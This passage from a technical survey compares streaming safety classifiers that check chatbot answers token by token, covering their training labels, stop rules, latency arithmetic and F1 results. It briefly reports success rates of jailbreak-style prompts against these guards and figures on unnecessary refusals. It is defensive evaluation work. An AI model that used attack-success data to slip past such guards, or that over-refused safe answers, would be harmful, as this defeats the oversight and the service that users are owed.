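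The F1 scores probably overstate how well the monitor works. Its test set is a held-out tenth of FineHarm, and Li and colleagues also fine-tuned ToxDectRoBERTa, a model for detecting toxic language, which scored 96.9 on the complete texts. FineHarm may therefore be a fairly easy test for any model trained on it. About 40% of the harmful responses they collected came from one uncensored model, while the benign ones all came from an existing dataset, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by writing style. Harmful responses are also about twice as long on average (416 words versus 216).

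The comparison at the start of this section is less exposed to these problems, because both models had the same backbone and data. The advantage of token-level training was largest at 7 billion parameters, where the monitor scored 97.5 on prefixes and the model trained on complete texts scored 78.6. That gap calls for some caution, because the 7-billion-parameter baseline's training may have gone badly. It scored 92.8 on complete responses, while the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline scored 98.2.

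### Labels built into the data

HaloGuard 2.0 avoids some of the guesswork by constructing responses with a known onset. For a corrective set of 106,043 responses, Lenin and colleagues had language models write a safe opening, such as a caveat or a refusal, separately from the harmful continuation, so the onset is the point where the two meet. About half of the unsafe responses in the set have such an opening.

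Each unsafe response is also paired with a safe response to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. Both come from the same generator, so a model can't use writing style to predict the label. This addresses the weakness in FineHarm's mix of sources. However, if the join between the two pieces reads unnaturally, a model could learn to predict the label from that instead.

In the larger first-phase set of 478,532 responses, the onsets were inferred. A judge model quoted the first harmful passage, and software located the quotation in the text. When two judges disagreed, the team left the response out of the loss. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in this set have any safe text before the harm, and Lenin and colleagues link this to the first-phase model's tendency to judge responses by their prompts.

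Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, HaloGuard 2.0 treats every token from the onset onwards as unsafe. Its loss emphasizes timing more by weighting tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times as heavily as other tokens in the first training phase and three times as heavily in the second. In the earlier 400-token response, 33 tokens fall inside that window. They would account for about 8% of the total weight if all tokens counted equally, and they account for 31% with a weight of five. Responses that are harmful from the first token get no extra weight, since they contain no change from safe to harmful text for the model to learn.

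The multilingual version is trained with cruder supervision. Its training data has labels only for complete responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, including any harmless opening.

#### A simpler head

HaloGuard 2.0's head skips the preparation step in Qwen's design and maps the hidden state directly to two scores:

p_t = Softmax(W h_t + b), taking the probability of "unsafe"

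The team's earlier prompt classifier, HaloGuard 1.0, writes its verdict as text. Lenin and colleagues did not keep that approach for streaming because writing a label after every response token would multiply the computation by the length of the label. The new head doesn't identify the kind of harm, so an operator who wants a category needs another model.

With the usual random starting weights, the small head's initial scores were so extreme that training collapsed and the model gave the same prediction for every input. Starting the head's weights at zero fixed the problem, because the model then begins with a probability of 50% for each label.

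### From token scores to a decision to stop

A system that scores each token needs a rule for when to stop the response. The Qwen team uses debouncing, which flags a response at token i only if tokens i − 1 and i are both classified as unsafe or controversial. The category at token i becomes the category of the whole response.

Debouncing reduces the false alarms that build up over a long response. In the earlier example of a safe 200-token response, requiring two flags in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm from 18% to about 0.02% if errors were independent. Errors cluster, so the real improvement will be smaller. Requiring a second flag also delays detection by one token and makes it impossible to flag a one-token answer.

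The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once it has labelled k tokens harmful, consecutive or not. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases precision from about 84% to 98% and lowers recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. The drawback of a running total is that isolated errors in a long answer can add up to k.

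HaloGuard 2.0 stops if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 each. Lenin and colleagues wanted a rule that could catch harmful answers of one to three tokens, which are rare in test sets.

These rules can stop the same text at different tokens. Suppose five tokens have harm scores of 0.20, 0.98, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.65, and the Qwen and Streaming Content Monitor rules count any score above 0.5 as harmful. HaloGuard's rule stops at the second token, the monitor's rule with k = 2 stops at the fourth, and Qwen's stops at the fifth.

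The rule is part of the software around the model, so it can differ between installations. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a wrapper that runs the model over a response and reports the worst severity at any token. By that description, a single flagged token is enough to flag the whole response, so the false alarm rate could be higher than in the Qwen team's tests. The wrapper also merges neighbouring flagged tokens into labelled spans, which would show a human reviewer where the problem is, unlike a verdict on the complete text.

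### What continuous checking costs

The Qwen team compared the speed of its two designs on a growing response. It reran Qwen3Guard-Gen on all the text so far after every 32 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processed each token once. Qwen3Guard-Stream's total time rose almost in proportion to the length of the response, and Qwen3Guard-Gen's rose much faster.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. A 1,024-token response needs 32 checks. The first covers 32 tokens, the second 64, and the last all 1,024:

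32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 32 × 528 = 16,896 tokens

For a 1,024-token response checked every 32 tokens, a generative model that rereads the response at each check processes 16,896 tokens. This is 16.5 times as many as the token-level model, which processes each token once. For a response of T tokens with a check every c tokens, rereading takes T(T/c + 1)/2 tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the length. At 2,048 tokens, the ratio is 32.5. These totals leave out the instructions and the user's prompt, which the generative model also has to process at every check.

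#### Caching

Much of this work is avoidable. Later text doesn't affect the computation at earlier tokens, so the software can save those results in a key-value cache. When new text arrives, the model reuses them and processes only the new tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream relies on the same principle. In the code example on Qwen's model card, the application passes in one new token and the saved state from the previous call.

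A generative classifier can use a cache too, but Qwen3Guard-Gen's input format limits the benefit. The format puts the instructions for the output after the conversation. Each time the response grows, those instructions follow different text, and the model has to process them again before it can write a new verdict. If the closing instructions take 100 tokens and the verdict 15, the 32 checks involve

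32 × (32 + 100 + 15) = 4,704 tokens

That is 4.6 times the token-level total, compared with 16.5 times without a cache. A generative classifier that put all its instructions before the conversation and gave a one-token verdict would need only about 1,056 tokens. The large gap in the Qwen team's test therefore comes more from resubmitting the full text each time and using a long output format than from any tokens unavoidably needed to write a verdict as text. Even with these changes, generative classifiers would still have too little training on unfinished responses.

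#### Many small steps

Token totals also don't show how much slower token-level checking can be. A graphics processor can handle hundreds of tokens in one pass in little more time than it needs for one, but a classifier that follows a live response gets its tokens one by one. The documentation for *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, a compressed copy of the 4-billion-parameter model, reports that classifying 1,000 finished samples took 78 seconds with one pass per sample and 6,224 seconds with one pass per token, with the same labels. An operator who only wants to review finished responses should therefore use a single pass, even with a token-level classifier.

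Scoring many responses at once recovers much of the lost efficiency. On one H100 processor, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22.2 milliseconds to score a new token for one response, and 23.7 milliseconds to score one for each of 64 responses together. Lenin and colleagues report the latter as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which is 23.7 divided by 64.

The 0.37 milliseconds is each token's share of the processor's time. Scoring any one user's token still takes 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard model can keep up with each response at up to about 42 tokens a second. It scores one token while the chatbot writes the next, so it adds no delay unless the chatbot writes faster than that. With a faster chatbot, the application would have to send several tokens per step or accept a growing lag.

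The time per step hardly changes as the response gets longer, rising from 22.6 milliseconds after 128 response tokens to 22.8 after 1,024. HaloGuard's backbone helps because 18 of its 24 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text.

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that checking a response as it is written saves time. If their monitor stops a response at a random point, the chatbot has on average written only about half of it, whereas a check at the end always requires the full response. This saving applies to harmful responses. The chatbot still writes safe responses in full, but the user can start reading them immediately.

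### Using the verdict to repair an answer

A system can also respond to an early verdict by revising the answer instead of stopping it. The Qwen team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, which removes the latest part of an answer when the guard model flags it and then steers the chatbot towards a safer continuation. The setup used a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five attempts.

The team tested CARE on Qwen3-4B, the same chatbot as in its reinforcement learning experiment. When the chatbot's reasoning mode was off, CARE raised the share of answers that a larger Qwen model rated safe from 47.5% to 85.7%. This was almost as much as reinforcement learning had raised it, and CARE did not change the chatbot. Ratings of answer quality also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4. CARE was less effective with reasoning on, raising the share of safe answers from 43.8% to 72.0%.

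The corrections delayed the user by the equivalent of 70 tokens on average with reasoning off, and 101 with it on. CARE originally used a generative guard model, but the Qwen team doesn't report results for that version in the same setup. The experiment therefore shows that a token-level classifier can do this job well, but not whether it does it better than a generative one.

When a token-level classifier stops a harmful response, the text between the start of the harmful content and the stop has already reached the user, unless the application holds some of it back in a buffer. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most dangerous subjects. At 50 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the text by 0.8 seconds, whereas holding back a complete 1,000-token answer delays it by 20 seconds.

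## Designs between the two

Of the systems released in 2025 and 2026, some write a verdict on unfinished text, and some use a classification head but wait for the complete answer. Others predict where an answer is heading, or run a fast classifier on everything and a slower model only on what the classifier flags.

### Written verdicts on unfinished answers

SentGuard checks an answer one sentence behind the chatbot. The application holds each new sentence in a buffer while SentGuard checks the question and everything written so far. Meanwhile, the chatbot writes the next sentence, which is also hidden from the user. If SentGuard classifies the text as safe, the application shows the checked sentence. Otherwise, the application stops or revises the answer.

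The software that Yu and colleagues use ends a "sentence" at every comma and full stop, including those in abbreviations and decimal numbers, so these units are shorter than ordinary sentences. In their latency test, the average answer has 160 tokens in 16 units, or about ten tokens each.

Even when a piece is only ten tokens long, SentGuard can finish checking it before the chatbot completes the next one. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average, and a chatbot writing 160 tokens a second takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens. The only added delay is the 36 milliseconds for the final check, whereas pausing the chatbot for all 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays from simulated chatbots, so a busy live service could be slower.

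SentGuard's training data includes about 52,600 partial conversations cut from complete ones. For harmful answers, most of the cuts are close to the first harmful sentence. Conversations cut before that sentence are labelled safe, and those cut after it are labelled unsafe. SentGuard writes its verdict ("safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe") before its supporting evidence, so the application can act without waiting for the evidence. In the streaming tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe.

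Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 69.6% and 9.3%. Qwen3Guard-Gen, rerun after every piece, averaged 77.9% and 18.5%. One of the five sets is Yu and colleagues' own, but SentGuard still detected more harmful answers on the other four, flagging 90.7% within two pieces compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both had false positive rates of about 8% on those four sets.

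These detection rates count any flag on a harmful answer, even one that comes before the harmful content. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 83% of harmful answers at the first piece, although those answers often run to several hundred tokens. Few openings that short can contain usable instructions, so SentGuard is probably reacting, at least in part, to signs that the chatbot is about to comply with a harmful request.

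Training on partial answers improved early detection, raising the share flagged within two pieces from 61.3% to 88.7% on the same test set. Yu and colleagues argue that this is more than a shift in threshold, because the gains persist later in the answer. But they give no false positive rates for this comparison, and a model that had only become stricter would also show gains throughout.

The SentGuard paper acknowledges that the system handles only text and that its buffer can't eliminate exposure. If SentGuard passes a sentence and detects the harm only later, the user has already read it.

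#### Guard Vector

A written verdict can be as short as one token. *Guard Vector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose between two reserved tokens, one for safe and one for unsafe, after every 100 characters of an answer. Prefixes count as safe until harmful content first appears, as in SentGuard's training data.

They also trained a version on complete answers only, then ran both versions on complete and unfinished Korean text. The F1 scores were:

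| Test set | Training text | Complete answers | Unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness Evaluation | Prefixes | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Harmlessness Evaluation | Complete answers | 98.8 | 83.6 |
| Kor Ethical QA | Prefixes | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Kor Ethical QA | Complete answers | 98.2 | 71.5 |

Training on prefixes lowered scores on complete answers by less than half a point and prevented a drop of 15 to 27 points on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues found a similar drop with a classification head, so the problem seems to come from the training text more than from how the model outputs its verdict.

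Most of the added errors are again likely to be false alarms. On a third Korean set, of only safe answers, the version trained on complete text passed 90.7% when it classified each answer whole but only 26.9% when it checked every prefix. The version trained on prefixes passed 98.1% when it checked every prefix. Only that version was also trained on examples meant to reduce over-refusal, so training on prefixes may not explain the whole gap.

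The "vector" in the title refers to a way of moving a moderation model into another language without training it again. Lee and colleagues subtract the weights of Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from it. The difference represents what the safety training changed. They then add it to a version of Llama 3.1 that another developer has trained further on Korean:

new weight = Korean weight + (guard weight − original weight)

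If safety training raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, and the same weight is 0.25 in the Korean model, the method adds the 0.04 difference to get 0.29. It leaves out the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers and some rescaling layers, and it requires all three models to have the same architecture.

On Kor Ethical QA, this raised F1 from 83.3 for Llama Guard 3 to 94.8, before any training on prefixes. The score barely changed on unfinished answers. F1 was 87.4 with a different Korean model, so the gain depends heavily on which model receives the vector, although Lee and colleagues describe the method as robust to that choice. F1 rose from 73.4 to 80.7 on a Japanese test set and from 43.5 to 48.1 on a Chinese one. The Chinese score is still too low to be of much practical use. The Japanese and Chinese tests used only complete answers.

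Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't share some of their training and test data. Kor Ethical QA is public, and they didn't train on it, so the results on it are the easiest for others to check.

### Classification heads on complete answers

Guard Vector gives its verdict as a single token, with no explanation. ResponseGuard generates no text at all, which makes it a useful test of whether written reasoning improves accuracy enough to justify the extra time it takes.

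ResponseGuard takes the hidden state h at the last token of the conversation and compares it with six reference vectors learned in training, two for safe responses and four for harmful ones. Each group gets a score:

z = log((1/K) Σ exp(cos(h, r_k) / 0.2)), summed over the K vectors r_k in the group

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The exponential gives the closest reference vectors the most weight, so a response can score highly by resembling just one kind of harm. The probability of harm is the logistic function of z_harm − z_safe. If h has a cosine of 0.6 with every harmful vector and 0.2 with every safe one, z_harm is 3, z_safe is 1, and the probability is 88%.

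ResponseGuard returns only this probability, whereas DuoGuard's head can also report a category of harm.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares ResponseGuard, which has 2 billion parameters, with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. Both accept images as well as text. ResponseGuard's training used the same 123,093 samples with the written reasoning removed. The average F1 scores, weighted by the size of each test set, were:

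| | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, text only | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Responses, text and images | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Prompts, text and images | 75.9 | 78.7 |

ResponseGuard was also about 150 times faster. Its small lead on responses comes from the weighting, since it does better on the two largest text sets and worse on the three smaller ones. With the five sets weighted equally, both models average 81.3. For text responses, the reasoning added a lot of delay and no clear gain in accuracy.

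GuardReasoner-VL's lead on prompts is mostly due to images. On text prompts, the two models are within about a point of each other. The paper suggests that both have trouble perceiving images and that reasoning isn't the main cause of the gap, because GuardReasoner-VL directs almost none of its attention to the image when it reaches a verdict. This explains the shared weakness better than it explains GuardReasoner-VL's lead.

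A further experiment regenerated the reasoning for the same inputs. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, and the length of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the verdict was right. The paper takes this as a sign that the model may reach a verdict first and then generate a justification for it. But useful reasoning would also tend to reach the same conclusion each time, so a stable verdict is weak evidence on its own. The two models also have different backbones, so a cleaner test would train the same backbone with and without the reasoning.

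### Predicting harm instead of detecting it

ResponseGuard can run on unfinished answers too, but like most streaming models it then judges the text so far. StreamGuard, the model in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Its training target for a prefix is the average harm score over M sampled continuations:

v = (1/M) Σ O(prefix + continuation m), summed over m = 1 to M

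O is the score that a judge model gives the completed answer, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. The main setup uses 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama and two Qwen models, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. At the last token the answer is complete, so the target is its actual label. The model itself is a backbone with a linear head that gives one risk score at every token.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels mark a prefix as unsafe only if it is also harmful on its own, a condition that StreamGuard's targets don't have. In the earlier example about a neighbour's flat, Qwen's procedure labels "Sure, I can help" safe, but StreamGuard's target for it is 0.9, because 90% of the continuations were harmful.

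The chatbot might instead answer, "Sure, I can help. Forcing a window is burglary, and you could go to prison. If you are worried about him, call the police." The complete answer is safe, and Qwen's procedure would label every token safe. A model that had learned StreamGuard's targets perfectly would still stop the answer at its opening, because the target there is 0.9 and the default threshold is 0.5.

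The forecast is still correct in this case, because a risk of 0.9 means that one continuation in ten is safe, and this answer was one of those. At a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect forecaster may stop an answer that had nearly an even chance of turning out safe. A higher threshold would stop fewer safe answers but would stop harmful ones later. A detector can also make mistakes on ambiguous openings, but one that works as intended lets them through until harmful content appears.

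Forecasting also gives low scores to safe openings such as "I" or "The", because it averages over possible continuations and most answers that begin with these words are harmless. Training every prefix on the final label would instead teach a model that these words are harmful whenever the answer later turns harmful.

#### What StreamGuard's tests measure

The main timing test uses 813 harmful responses from the Qwen team's test set, in which annotators marked the sentence where the harm begins. A flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of responses on time and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size, in strict mode, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

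This is weak evidence for forecasting. The set contains no safe responses, so a model that flagged everything at the first word would score 100%. In 91% of the responses the harm begins in the first sentence, so a model has little time to predict it.

A separate test, XSTest, includes safe responses that resemble harmful ones. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so the better timing didn't come with more false alarms. Among the smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard wrongly flagged 6.0% and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.9%. Neither test isolates safe answers with ambiguous openings, where forecasting should cause the most false alarms.

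An experiment with the training targets shows the trade-off more directly. The StreamGuard team replaced the average over continuations with the score of either the most harmful continuation or the least harmful one:

| Target for each prefix | Flagged on time | Missed | Safe XSTest responses flagged | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
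| Least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Scoring a prefix by its most harmful sampled continuation marks it as dangerous if any continuation is harmful. This catches more harm on time but increases false alarms by half. Scoring by the least harmful continuation marks the prefix as dangerous only once every sampled continuation is harmful, which is too late for many responses.

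The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of responses when one Llama model wrote all the continuations, and for 85.9% when one Qwen model did. An operator's chatbot may behave differently from either. If it usually follows a risky opening with a refusal or a warning, a StreamGuard model trained on less cautious continuations will overestimate the risk.

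The targets are attached to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so they can be reused for models that split text differently. The team used targets made for Llama to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama model of the same size.

Because sampling continuations for long responses takes a lot of compute, the team labelled the beginning of each long response densely and the rest more sparsely. When it thinned the labels further, average F1 stayed between 81.1 and 82.0.

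### Cascades

A cascade runs a lightweight classifier on all text and passes only what it flags to a slower, more thorough model. The first classifier can add almost no computation if it uses hidden states that the chatbot has already computed, as ShieldHead does. Kelp, which *Predict, Don't React* places in the same family, also models how the risk develops over an answer. PGuard combines this approach with a cascade by scoring tokens in the pass that generates them and sending only flagged text to a reasoning guard.

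Suppose a cheap classifier costs 1 unit per response and a reasoning guard costs 150, roughly the ratio between ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL. If the classifier escalates 2% of responses, the average cost is

1 + 0.02 × 150 = 4 units

Running the reasoning guard on every response would take 150 units, or 37.5 times as much computation. If the classifier reads the chatbot's own hidden states and adds almost no computation, the average falls to about 3 units. The escalated 2% of responses account for most of that, and they still have to wait for the full reasoning.

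Accuracy is less forgiving. Take 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. The classifier flags 200, of which 80 are harmful. Suppose the reasoning guard gives the right verdict on 90% of what it receives, harmful or safe:

| | Harmful responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 80 | 120 |
| Still flagged after reasoning | 72 | 12 |
| Not blocked | 28 | 9,888 |

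The reasoning guard raises precision from 40% to 86% but lowers recall from 80% to 72%. The 20 harmful responses that the classifier missed never reach the guard, and the guard wrongly releases eight more. The cascade's recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the guard's recall on the responses it receives, so even a perfect guard would leave recall at 80%.

An operator can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more harmful responses. If that raised its recall to 95% and the share of responses it escalates to 10%, the cascade would catch about 86 of the 100 harmful responses. Average compute would rise from 4 units to 16, and the number of safe responses blocked would rise from 12 to about 90.

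#### FreoStream

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which the slower model also forecasts the rest of the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters in the main version, checks each token. When it flags one, a verifier made from the same backbone with a small set of added weights writes a summary of how the answer is likely to continue, its reasoning about the answer as a whole, and a verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both models judge it unsafe.

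StreamGuard's forecast can stop an answer that contains nothing harmful yet. FreoStream's verifier can only overrule a flag, so its forecast helps keep safe answers with alarming openings from being blocked. For instance, Qwen3Guard-Stream might flag the word "overdose" in a phrase about how overdoses happen, and the verifier could overrule the flag if it predicts that the answer will go on to discuss prevention.

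Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on sensitive but harmless prompts and on jailbreak-style prompts. With GPT-4o generating the answers, adding the verifier cut the rate of unnecessary refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, unnecessary refusals fell from 20.9% to 9.4%, and successful attacks stayed at about 6.4%. These results fit the arithmetic above, since the verifier removes false alarms but can't catch harm that was missed.

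FreoStream does resist attacks better than the original Qwen3Guard-Stream, which let 17.2% of them succeed with GPT-4o. That gain comes from further training of the token-level classifier. Wang and colleagues start with two gradients, which are the directions in which training would adjust the weights. One, g_s, comes from safety labels for individual tokens, and the other, g_r, comes from the reasoning data. They keep only the part of g_r that lies along g_s and add it to g_s:

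g = g_s + λc g_s = (1 + λc) g_s

The number c measures how far g_r points in the same direction as g_s, and λ is a setting. The right-hand side is always a multiple of g_s, so the reasoning data can change the size of a training step but can't add a new direction to what the classifier learns from the safety labels. Those labels come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labeled answers to prompts that include rewritten jailbreaks. Ordinary training on these labels might have produced much of the same gain. The ablation removes the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

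Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier depends on the quality of its predictions and that running it alongside the classifier adds some delay and complexity. In their tests, the total running time was close to that of Qwen3Guard-Stream alone. But the verifier may generate up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and the chatbot keeps generating text in the meantime. The application can either hold back the flagged text until the verdict arrives, which interrupts the stream, or display it and risk showing the user harmful content that the classifier had caught.

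## How much accuracy is lost by judging each token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the cost of token-level classification at around two F1 points on average. The Qwen team ran both forms on the same test sets: seven of English prompts, seven of English responses, three of Chinese prompts and four of Chinese responses. Most of the Chinese sets are translations of English ones. The published averages, with the generative form first and the token-level form second, are:

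| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 / 86.3 | 89.3 / 89.1 | 90.0 / 88.3 |
| English responses | 82.0 / 79.2 | 83.7 / 81.8 | 83.9 / 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 84.1 | 85.1 / 84.4 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 / 81.9 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 87.1 / 85.0 |

The generative classifier scores higher than the token-level classifier in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The gap is 2.5 points on responses and 0.9 on prompts. A larger backbone doesn't reliably improve the token-level classifier, whose 8-billion-parameter version scores lower than the 4-billion one on English prompts and responses.

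### The effect of picking a mode for each test set

These are headline averages, which use the better mode for each test set. In practice, an operator has to settle on one mode without knowing the right answers. The full scores of the 8-billion-parameter models on English prompts show how much the choice matters:

| Test set | Generative, strict | Generative, loose | Token-level, strict | Token-level, loose |
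|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 84.4 |

In strict mode throughout, the averages are:

- Generative: 603.6 / 7 = 86.2
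- Token-level: 607.0 / 7 = 86.7

On English prompts, the token-level form trails the generative form by 1.7 points in the published results, which use the better of strict and loose mode for each test set. If strict mode is used for every set, the token-level form leads by 0.5 points. If loose mode is used for every set, the generative form leads by 0.8 points, 86.3 to 85.5. Compared with strict mode alone, picking the better mode for each set raises the generative form's average by 3.8 points and the token-level form's by only 1.6. The published gap therefore comes mainly from the generative form's larger gain from switching modes.

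The generative form gains more because its scores differ more between strict and loose modes. Switching from strict to loose raises its ToxicChat score by 13.9 points, compared with 4.8 for the token-level form. This wider range helps an operator who knows which policy it wants. An operator with rules like those behind Aegis would get a score of 91.4 from the generative form in strict mode and 85.7 from the token-level form.

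The token-level form's strict mode seems to be milder than the generative form's, which helps it on the permissive ToxicChat and OpenAI sets and hurts it on Aegis. Without ToxicChat, the generative form leads by 89.1 to 88.6. The token-level form's overall lead in strict mode therefore doesn't show that it is better at recognising harmful prompts.

The same calculation for every size and language gives these strict-mode averages, again with the generative form first:

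| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 84.7 / 84.7 | 85.6 / 86.2 | 86.2 / 86.7 |
| English responses | 81.6 / 79.2 | 83.6 / 81.6 | 83.6 / 80.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 78.0 / 78.6 | 80.6 / 80.1 | 81.5 / 81.9 |
| Chinese responses | 84.8 / 81.9 | 85.8 / 84.9 | 85.9 / 84.5 |

On prompts, the average scores of the generative and token-level forms differ by at most 0.6 points. One of these averages is uncertain. The Qwen team's main results give the 4-billion-parameter generative model 85.6 on WildGuardTest prompts in strict mode, but its ablation gives what appears to be the same model 88.4. The higher figure would raise the model's average to 86.0, close to the token-level form's 86.2.

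When classifying responses, the generative model scores 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the token-level model at every size. The English averages include Think, the Qwen team's own set of reasoning traces and answers. Without Think, the 8-billion-parameter models average 83.6 (generative) and 80.4 (token-level). Lenin and colleagues use these figures in their comparison.

Loose mode makes the token-level form look much worse on Chinese responses. At 8 billion parameters, it averages 79.7, compared with 85.3 for the generative form. About two-thirds of that gap comes from the set of politically sensitive responses, where the token-level form drops from 90.9 in strict mode to 70.5 in loose mode, probably because it labels many of the harmful responses "controversial". The generative form drops only from 90.4 to 85.3. An operator who replaces one form with the other should therefore test the mode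 again, since "loose" may not have the same effect in both.

### Whether missing context explains the gap

The Qwen team attributes the token-level form's lower scores to its seeing only part of the context. That limit doesn't apply to prompts, because both forms read the complete prompt before labeling it, and their scores on prompts are almost equal when both use the same mode. This suggests that replacing the written verdict with a classification head reduces accuracy only slightly by itself, although the two forms also differ in their training.

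Missing context could lower the token-level form's score on responses because later text can't undo a flag. Suppose an answer describes how a scam works and then explains how to avoid it. The generative form classifies both parts together, but the token-level form may flag the first part before the second exists.

Missing context is a poor explanation for missed harm. The token-level classifier misses a harmful response only if it flags none of the tokens, including the last, where it has the full context. If missing context were the only difference between the two classifiers, the token-level one would catch at least as many harmful responses as the generative one and lose only precision. The Qwen team reports only F1 for the token-level classifier, so the results don't show directly whether this happened.

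#### False alarms on XSTest

XSTest is good for finding extra false alarms because its responses answer prompts that sound risky but are mostly harmless. Lenin and colleagues report that 17.5% of its 446 responses are harmful, which makes 78 harmful responses and 368 safe ones.

In strict mode, the 4-billion-parameter generative form has a published score of 92.7 on this set and the token-level form scores 88.5, a gap of 4.2 points. The token-level form's published score of 88.9 comes from loose mode, so it is not directly comparable with the 92.7.

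A gap of that size amounts to only a few responses. If both forms caught 76 of the 78 harmful responses, the generative form would have made about 10 false alarms and the token-level form about 18:

- Generative: 2 × 76 / (2 × 76 + 10 + 2) = 92.7%
- Token-level: 2 × 76 / (2 × 76 + 18 + 2) = 88.4%

There is some evidence that false alarms explain the difference. In the StreamGuard team's tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.9% of safe XSTest responses, or about 18 of 368. The generative form can't have made more than 12 false alarms, because a thirteenth would bring its F1 below 92.7 even if it had caught all 78 harmful responses. If both teams used the same responses, the token-level form made at least six more false alarms. HaloGuard 2.0's errors on XSTest are similar, with about 20 false alarms and five misses.

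#### Gaps that false alarms don't explain

XSTest is only one of the six public sets of English responses. These are the strict-mode scores of the 8-billion-parameter models on all six, with the share of harmful responses that Lenin and colleagues give for each:

| Test set | Harmful responses | Generative | Token-level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 86.6 | 85.9 | 0.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 70.5 | 64.6 | 5.9 |
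| HarmBench | 50.0% | 87.2 | 85.0 | 2.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 86.1 | 82.6 | 3.5 |
| XSTest | 17.5% | 92.1 | 87.5 | 4.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 78.9 | 77.0 | 1.9 |

False alarms don't seem to cause most of the loss. If they did, the gaps should generally be largest where most responses are safe. XSTest fits that pattern, but WildGuardTest has an even higher share of safe responses and a gap of only 1.9 points. The largest gap is on SafeRLHF, where more than half of the responses are harmful.

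The gap on SafeRLHF also widens with model size. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the generative form improves from 69.8 to 70.5, but the token-level form falls from 67.6 to 64.6. Missing context doesn't explain this change, because both token-level models receive the same prefixes, so something about the larger model or its training must be responsible.

False alarms should also build up over long responses, but the token-level classifier does well on Think, whose reasoning traces tend to be long. Its F1 is higher than the generative classifier's at 4 billion parameters (85.4 to 84.0) and only 0.4 points lower at 8 billion. False alarms affect F1 less when most of a test set is harmful, so a false positive rate would make this result stronger evidence.

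Some very early false alarms may come from a model relying too much on the prompt rather than from seeing too little of the response. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, the average harm score was 0.59 for safe responses that the model went on to flag and 0.24 for those it didn't. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the prompt must have caused the difference, since the response had barely begun.

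### Training against isolated false alarms

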